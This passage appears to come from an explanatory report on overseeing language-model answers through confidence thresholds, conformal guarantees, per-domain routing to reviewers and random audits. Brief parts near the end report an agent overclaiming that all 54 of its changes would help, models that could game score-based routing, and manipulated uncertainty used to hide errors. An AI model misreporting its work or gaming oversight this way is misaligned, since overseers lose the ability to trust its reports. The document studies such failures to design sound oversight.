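Suppose the margins in one group follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Accuracy is 69% without a threshold and 82% at a threshold of 1. In a group with mean −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because the most confident predictions are mostly wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions that meet a mild condition, a higher threshold raises accuracy if at least half of the predictions are right without one, and lowers it otherwise. Domain B's margins aren't symmetric, so this result doesn't apply there, and accuracy stays at 70% when a threshold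 is added.

Training with group DRO, which focuses on the worst-performing group, largely solved the problem. It brought the groups' accuracies closer together, and a higher threshold then consistently improved accuracy in the worst group. But an operator who buys access to a finished model can't train it this way.

Later tests had mixed results. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that withholding uncertain predictions reduced errors but did not make outcomes more balanced between demographic groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested systems that predict how students will answer questions. When the systems withheld 20% of predictions overall, they withheld 19–22% for every gender group, but 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones. The paper doesn't describe this as unfair, since the difference may reflect how hard the predictions are.

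Withholding answers can also disadvantage a group whose accepted answers are accurate. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* tested three commercial services on requests to a voice assistant, using a confidence threshold of 0.9. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna handled 59% of English requests automatically, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. When a service got a request right in both English and another language, it still accepted the English version more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points. At most 8.2% of accepted answers were wrong in any language, so the main disadvantage for speakers of other languages was being referred to a person more often. Translating requests into English first cut the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

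In languages other than English, a model's confidence can also fall less than its accuracy. Across 325 pairs of a model and a language, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that accuracy was 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A confidence threshold chosen on English questions will therefore tend to accept more errors in other languages. An operator needs to measure both coverage and errors in each domain, because a single threshold can accept too few answers or too many errors.

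### Guarantees for each domain

A confidence threshold that meets an error target on test questions may miss it on new ones. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* chose a threshold for each language that kept the error rate at or below 5% on half the data. On the other half, the error rate exceeded 5% about half the time, because the thresholds left no margin for chance.

Conformal methods add that margin. The version for selective prediction works like this:

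1. Collect marked answers from the model.
2. For each possible threshold, count the answers it would accept, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
3. Find the upper limit $U$, the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ answers would have a probability of only 5%.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping $U$ within the target.

The aim is 95% confidence that the true error rate is within the target, provided that future questions resemble the marked ones. But that confidence applies only to the average across domains. In the example, the original threshold accepts 827 answers, 42 of them wrong, so $U$ is about 6.5%. The threshold would pass a 10% target even though 30% of the accepted answers in domain B are wrong. For domain A alone, $U$ is about 3.6%, which would pass a 5% target.

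In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested how a change in the mix of questions affects error rates. They chose thresholds for three small models using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then made half of the test questions hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3 4B. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, it exceeded the target in 0%, 0% and 11% of trials, respectively.

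Those difficulty levels came from the same confidence scores as the thresholds, which could have exaggerated the effect. When Salem and colleagues used another model's scores to define difficulty, the single threshold still failed in 31–39% of trials, while the separate thresholds failed in 2–7%.

Their own method arranges groups in a tree, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within a subject. It applies the Bonferroni correction described earlier, so the guarantee covers all the groups at once. It tries the threshold for the narrowest group first and moves to a broader group if that threshold doesn't accept the answer. On the science questions, errors stayed within the target in all 500 trials for Qwen and Llama, but the share of questions answered fell to 48% for both models, from 85% for Qwen and 70% for Llama.

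If a weak domain has no threshold of its own, using a broader group's threshold is risky. The broader group's guarantee covers only the average of the answers that reach it, which could again hide errors in the weak domain. Sending the weak domain's answers to a reviewer would be safer.

The main drawback of these guarantees is that they need labelled data. Even if none of the accepted answers is wrong, a domain needs at least 29 of them to support a 10% error target and 59 to support a 5% target. Covering ten domains at once raises the 5% requirement to 104 per domain. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama to a new test, the system could accept no questions with 25 labelled examples, 28% with 50, and 70% with 500. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, a stricter procedure needed at least 300 labelled answers per language to certify a threshold in more than half of cases, and it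 managed this on only two of the three services.

Other conformal methods, which return a set of possible answers that should include the right one, pool data from all groups, but small groups still get weaker guarantees. In one result from *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), a group's allowance for error is inversely proportional to its share of the data, so a group with a tenth of the data gets ten times the allowance for the whole dataset.

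A conformal method cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the model's confidence scores don't. In B, about 30% of the accepted answers would be wrong at any threshold, so a correct procedure would nearly always refuse to certify a threshold and leave all of B for review. Errors in marking the answers also matter. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, the share of questions Qwen could answer fell from 85% to 9%.

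### Recognising the domain

To treat B differently, the system must identify which questions belong to B. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of B's questions but also assigns 5% of A's questions to B. Under full review of B, the number of reviews rises from 253 to about 282, and the number of missed errors from 18 to about 19.5. Both increases are modest, but a third of the answers in B's review queue now come from A. The calculation assumes that misclassified questions are no harder than others. If the classifier tends to miss unusual questions that the model also gets wrong, the system would miss more errors than this estimate.

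Many tasks span more than one domain. If a task needs one step from domain A, where the model is right 90% of the time, and one from domain B, where it is right 70% of the time, the model has a 63% chance of getting both right, assuming the two are independent. If it reported 90% confidence in the whole task, as would be appropriate for A alone, it would be far too confident.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own performance on 112 tasks that each combined two of eight domains, such as arithmetic and logic. All 16 models had an average confidence above 73%, but none got more than 54% of the tasks right.

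Wang also reports a measure of how much worse calibration is on combined tasks than in single domains, with values from 0.43 to 0.76. These values may exaggerate the problem. If each task counts as either right or wrong, even a perfectly calibrated model that reports 70% confidence will be off by 0.42 on average. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is better evidence of overconfidence.

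The simplest rule is to treat a mixed task as belonging to the weakest domain it involves. This is cautious, but if 40% of tasks involve some B, at least 40% would need full review. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends conformal guarantees to overlapping groups and to items that belong only partly to a group, but the method still needs enough data for each group. The domain labels can also be unreliable. Another model checked the labels on 297 of Wang's tasks and flagged 54 as doubtful.

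### Do models act on what they know about themselves?

An operator could tell the model which domains it is weak in and let it decide when to ask for help. Wang tested this with two-part tasks under four conditions. The failure rate is the share of parts from a weak domain on which the model went ahead and got the answer wrong:

| Condition | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores for each domain | 0.605 |
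| It also gets instructions on how to use them | 0.514 |
| An external system routes tasks by those scores | 0.143 |

Showing models their scores made no measurable difference, and instructions helped only a little. External routing seems to reduce failures far more, but part of that reduction comes from how failures are counted. Escalated tasks never count as failures, so a system that escalated everything would have no recorded failures.

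The same problem affects Wang's comparison between routing by domain and a confidence threshold that escalates the same number of tasks. Routing by domain left no failures, while the threshold left 32%. But the measure counts only failures in weak domains, where the domain router escalates every task.

In the same experiment, the model would have failed on 61% of the escalated tasks without escalation, so 39% of the escalations were unnecessary. Overall success still rose from 37% to 48% when whoever took over was right only about half of the time. If they were right 80% of the time, the gain would be about 25 percentage points.

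Wang defines a weak domain as one where a model scores below its own median, so about half of the domains count as weak even for an excellent model. Most of the models are also old. The evidence therefore supports external routing more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of how much routing would help.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) provides further evidence that a model has no special advantage in using its own record. When models used their measured history to predict their own behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for a different model given the same history. An operator can therefore keep the record of errors outside the model and apply it with ordinary software.

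### When the mix or the model changes

If domain B grows from 10% to 30% of traffic and nothing else changes, the original system misses 86 errors per 1,000 answers instead of 42, and flags 46% of errors instead of 65%. But the number of answers it sends for review barely changes, from 173 to 179, so an operator who watched only the size of the review queue would see nothing wrong. Tracking each domain's share of traffic would reveal the shift.

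Changing the prompt can also invalidate a threshold. Salem and colleagues set one for a 10% error target, then changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among accepted answers rose to 20%. A new threshold lowered it to 7%, but the share of questions the system answered fell from 67% to 36%. Even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change confidence enough to alter decisions, according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026).

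A new model may have different weak domains from its predecessor, as the large changes between model generations in Cacioli's atlas suggest, so an oversight system shouldn't automatically reuse the old list. One cautious approach is to start with full review in every important domain, then relax it as graded answers accumulate.

Everyday user feedback can help an oversight system update its record of where self-assessments are reliable, but that feedback has gaps. When Yin and colleagues estimated accuracy in each subject by counting simulated users' reactions, the estimates scored 0.852, where 1 is perfect. Correcting the mistaken reactions raised the score to 0.886, and the rest of the shortfall came from answers without usable feedback. A system that reviews only low-confidence answers has a similar gap, because it collects little evidence about the answers it accepts.

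### Auditing accepted answers

Random audits fill this gap. The operator draws a random sample of accepted answers, and someone checks them without regard to the model's confidence. If a share $p$ of accepted answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ audited answers is $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 5%, this falls below 5% when $n$ reaches 59:

$$0.95^{59} = 0.0485$$

If 59 audited answers contain no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. The conformal method uses the same calculation. The rule of three approximates the upper limit on the error rate as $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of audited answers.

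A good system will often fail this test. In domain A, only 2.4% of accepted answers are wrong, but a sample of 59 has only about a 24% chance of containing no errors. A larger sample can allow for some errors, since one error in 93 answers, or two in 124, supports the same conclusion as none in 59. The operator should fix the sample size in advance, because sampling until the results look good makes the conclusion unreliable.

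Auditing a sample drawn from all accepted answers can miss a weak domain, just as an average score can hide one. In the example, only about six of 59 sampled answers would come from B. Sampling each domain separately is better, and a few audits are enough to expose a severe failure. If 30% of B's accepted answers are wrong, ten audits have a 97% chance of finding at least one error. Showing that a domain is safe takes many more audits, at least 59 per domain, or 590 for ten domains.

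Auditors also miss errors. If they notice only 80% of them, finding none in 59 answers supports an upper limit of about 6.3% on the error rate, instead of 5%. Audits also can't undo harm from answers that the system has already acted on.

### Should self-assessment decide anything?

Some researchers would use self-assessment only to supplement outside evidence, never to decide whether the system accepts an answer. Their best argument is that a worthless self-assessment can look the same as a useful one. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an AI agent made repeated changes intended to raise a conversion rate. It claimed that all 54 would help, but 56% brought no improvement or made things worse. A gate that relied on the agent's claims accepted every change it checked. This is one agent on one kind of task, but no threshold applied to its claims could have separated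 the changes that helped from those that didn't.

Self-assessments can also become less reliable once decisions depend on them. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people service while keeping its accuracy high. Wang warns that models could learn to game a system that routes tasks by their scores. Good test results may not guarantee reliable self-assessments in real use, since the experts AISI interviewed disagree about whether honesty training carries over.

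The best argument for gating is that it uses reviewers' time well where the signal works. In domain A, reviewers check 153 answers and catch 72 of the 90 errors. If they picked answers at random, they would catch about 15 errors in 153 checks and need 720 checks to catch 72. Ignoring confidence everywhere because of a problem in B would give up this benefit in A.

A developer can gate answers by training the model to decline questions, or an operator can apply an external threshold to the model's confidence. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of such training came largely from better answers, not better decisions about when to decline. With an external threshold, the operator can change the rule for one domain without retraining the model.

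A related dispute is whether a model should abandon a conclusion when its self-assessment is negative. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) draws on the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio to set out the strongest case for doing so. In this argument, if these warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell which ones are mistaken, always obeying them works better than always ignoring them.

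Agolli replies that an agent may have information about its reasoning that its self-assessment can't use. If so, the self-assessment's overall reliability is a poor guide to how reliable it is when it disagrees with the agent. Suppose the self-assessment is right about 900 of 1,000 conclusions and rejects 100 that the agent would keep. It could be right about 860 of the other 900 but only 40 of these 100. Letting it veto the agent would then discard 60 sound conclusions to remove 40 bad ones. Training the agent to avoid such conflicts might not help, because the self-assessment could learn to approve whatever the agent keeps.

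Agolli instead proposes letting a negative assessment trigger a check, a caveat or a delay without automatically overruling the conclusion. The routing system in the example already does this by sending flagged answers to reviewers. If it discarded them all instead, it would remove 78 errors but lose 95 correct answers.

Both sides can therefore accept low confidence as a reason to check an answer, but they disagree about whether high confidence is a good enough reason to skip the check. In A, an operator with audit results can justify skipping it if a 2.4% error rate is tolerable, while in B, high confidence does not justify skipping it. For actions such as deleting data or transferring large sums, even A's error rate may be too high, and the system should require outside evidence however confident the model is.
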